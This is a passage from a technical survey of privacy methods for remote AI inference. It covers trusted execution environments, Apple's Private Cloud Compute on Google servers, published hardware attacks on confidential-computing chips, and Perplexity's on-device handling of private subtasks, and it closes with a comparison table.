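Unmodified software was 30 to 40% slower in some set-ups, mainly because the main processor has to encrypt every instruction it sends to the graphics processor. In a simplified test with about 181 instructions per step, protection increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the instructions, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test whether the protection works. They also left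 out the time for attestation and for starting the protected machine.

Many phones and laptops have TEEs too. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one to run a company's model on the user's device without letting the user copy it. This takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the model unprotected. The input never leaves the device, so this approach could remove the need for a mask if the company keeps its model on servers only to keep it secret.

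### Apple's private cloud on Google's servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. The service ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers until June 2026, when the company announced that Google's servers would handle some of the work, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Google Cloud (2026) says that Apple and Google developed the platform together, with help from Intel and Nvidia.

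Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* sets the same requirements for both versions. For example, the server must not keep a user's data after answering, administrators must have no special access to a running machine, and outside researchers must be able to check the software. An Apple device sends data only to software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all of that software for inspection.

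Apple supplements the protected chips on Google's servers with a cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. New entries can be added to the ledger, but old ones can't be changed. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so compromising one should not be enough. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

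### Attacks on protected chips

Since 2025, several research groups have broken the protection of server chips, some with cheap equipment. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent under $1,000 on a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The chips encrypt this traffic, but the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker can build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings.

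With this method, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel processors use for attestation. They could then sign false reports for any machine, and they passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs without protection. A user's device would have treated such a machine as safe and sent it data.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different attack that uses $159 of parts. A circuit blocks some of the processor's writes to memory. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor doesn't detect the missing writes. On Intel servers in their default mode, each attempt to switch a protected machine into debug mode had a 50% chance of success, and debug mode let the attacker read the machine's memory. The attacker could also forge attestation, even in Intel's stronger mode. The attacker needs brief physical access to the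 server to install the circuit, but can do the rest remotely.

The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) calls them out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. The company that houses the server usually also runs its software. As *AMD SEV-SNP* explains, users do not have to trust that company's software, but they still have to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware.

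Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD servers that redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. Startup checks appear to succeed, but important memory protections never switch on. The attacker can then read or change a protected machine's memory, or forge attestation. *SKYFALL* describes a side-channel attack, in which privileged software recovers data from traces that a protected machine leaves in the processor's cache.

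The connection to the server can also be attacked. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker can redirect a device to a compromised machine after the device has checked a genuine one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests in WhatsApp.

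These attacks matter less if the server is honest but curious, as masking research usually assumes, because such an operator would not install a secret circuit or forge attestation. A TEE gives good protection against an operator who only looks at the data it receives, while many masks fail against that same operator. But De Meulemeester and colleagues also list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways for someone else to reach the hardware.

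One defense is to check where a server is, or to accept only particular processors in secure buildings, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. Apple's record of approved machines could serve a similar purpose. A device could also send masked features to a TEE, so that an attacker who broke into the TEE would not immediately get the original picture. The system would then have both the mask's accuracy loss and the cost of the protected hardware.

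### Keeping the private part of a task at home

Perplexity took another approach in September 2026 with a system for Macs that divides a task instead of a network. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) explains that a large model in the cloud breaks the task into smaller ones, does the web research and difficult reasoning itself, and passes anything that involves private files to a smaller model on the user's computer.

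In one demonstration, a lawyer updated a draft using confidential case files on a Mac while the cloud model searched public case law. Perplexity says the system sent only anonymised legal questions to the cloud. Before anything leaves the computer, a classifier called Privacy Gate looks for names, addresses, account numbers and other secrets. If it finds any, the user decides whether to share them or have the local model handle that part of the task.

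The server cannot reconstruct a file that it never receives in any form. However, like redaction, the system depends on recognising what is private. A question about an unusual dispute may still identify the client, even if it contains no names. The smaller model also handles the private part of the work, and the user needs a computer that can run it. Two of the three models on offer have 35 billion parameters, far too many for a camera or sensor.

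None of these services protects inputs by splitting a network's layers. Apple and Meta use protected hardware, and Perplexity runs a complete model on each side. The Stained Glass Transform is a commercial mask, but the server still runs the whole model. Layer-splitting masks such as PAN and PATROL were tested in research, not in services with real users.

The table compares the main options. Times and accuracies come from different tasks and machines.

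| Method | Assurance | Device's work | Delay | Accuracy | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned first layers | Tests against known attacks; some bounds | First few layers; 26 to 102 ms on a phone for PAN | Little beyond normal split inference | Usually 1 to 5 points lower on CIFAR-10 | Whoever trained and tested the mask |
| Secret extra network (PriMask) | Tests against known attacks | Up to 21 ms on a phone | Little beyond normal remote inference | 1 to 5 points lower without adversarial training | The third party that makes the mask |
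| Homomorphic encryption with a split | Proof, if certain mathematical problems are hard | About 17 seconds and a 95 MB upload | 17 minutes per picture on average; days for a batch | 4.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 | No server operator |
| One-time masks (VeriSplit) | Perfect with numbers that wrap around; weaker in VeriSplit | 13 to 14 seconds per mask, plus the non-linear layers | 26 to 28 seconds, against 82 locally | Unchanged unless masks are very large | Whoever prepares the masks, if not the device |
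| Several servers (PrivDFS) | Tests against known attacks | One convolution layer, mixing and a small final network | Slowest of the servers | 4.3 points lower on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on faces | Server operators not to cooperate |
| Trusted hardware | Chip protection and attestation, with known attacks | Checking attestation and ordinary encryption | 1 to 3% when well configured | Unchanged | Chip makers, the software's author and whoever houses the server |
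| Private subtasks on the device (Perplexity) | Private data stays local if the system recognises it | A complete smaller model | Depends on the computer | That of the smaller model for private parts | Perplexity's software and classifier |
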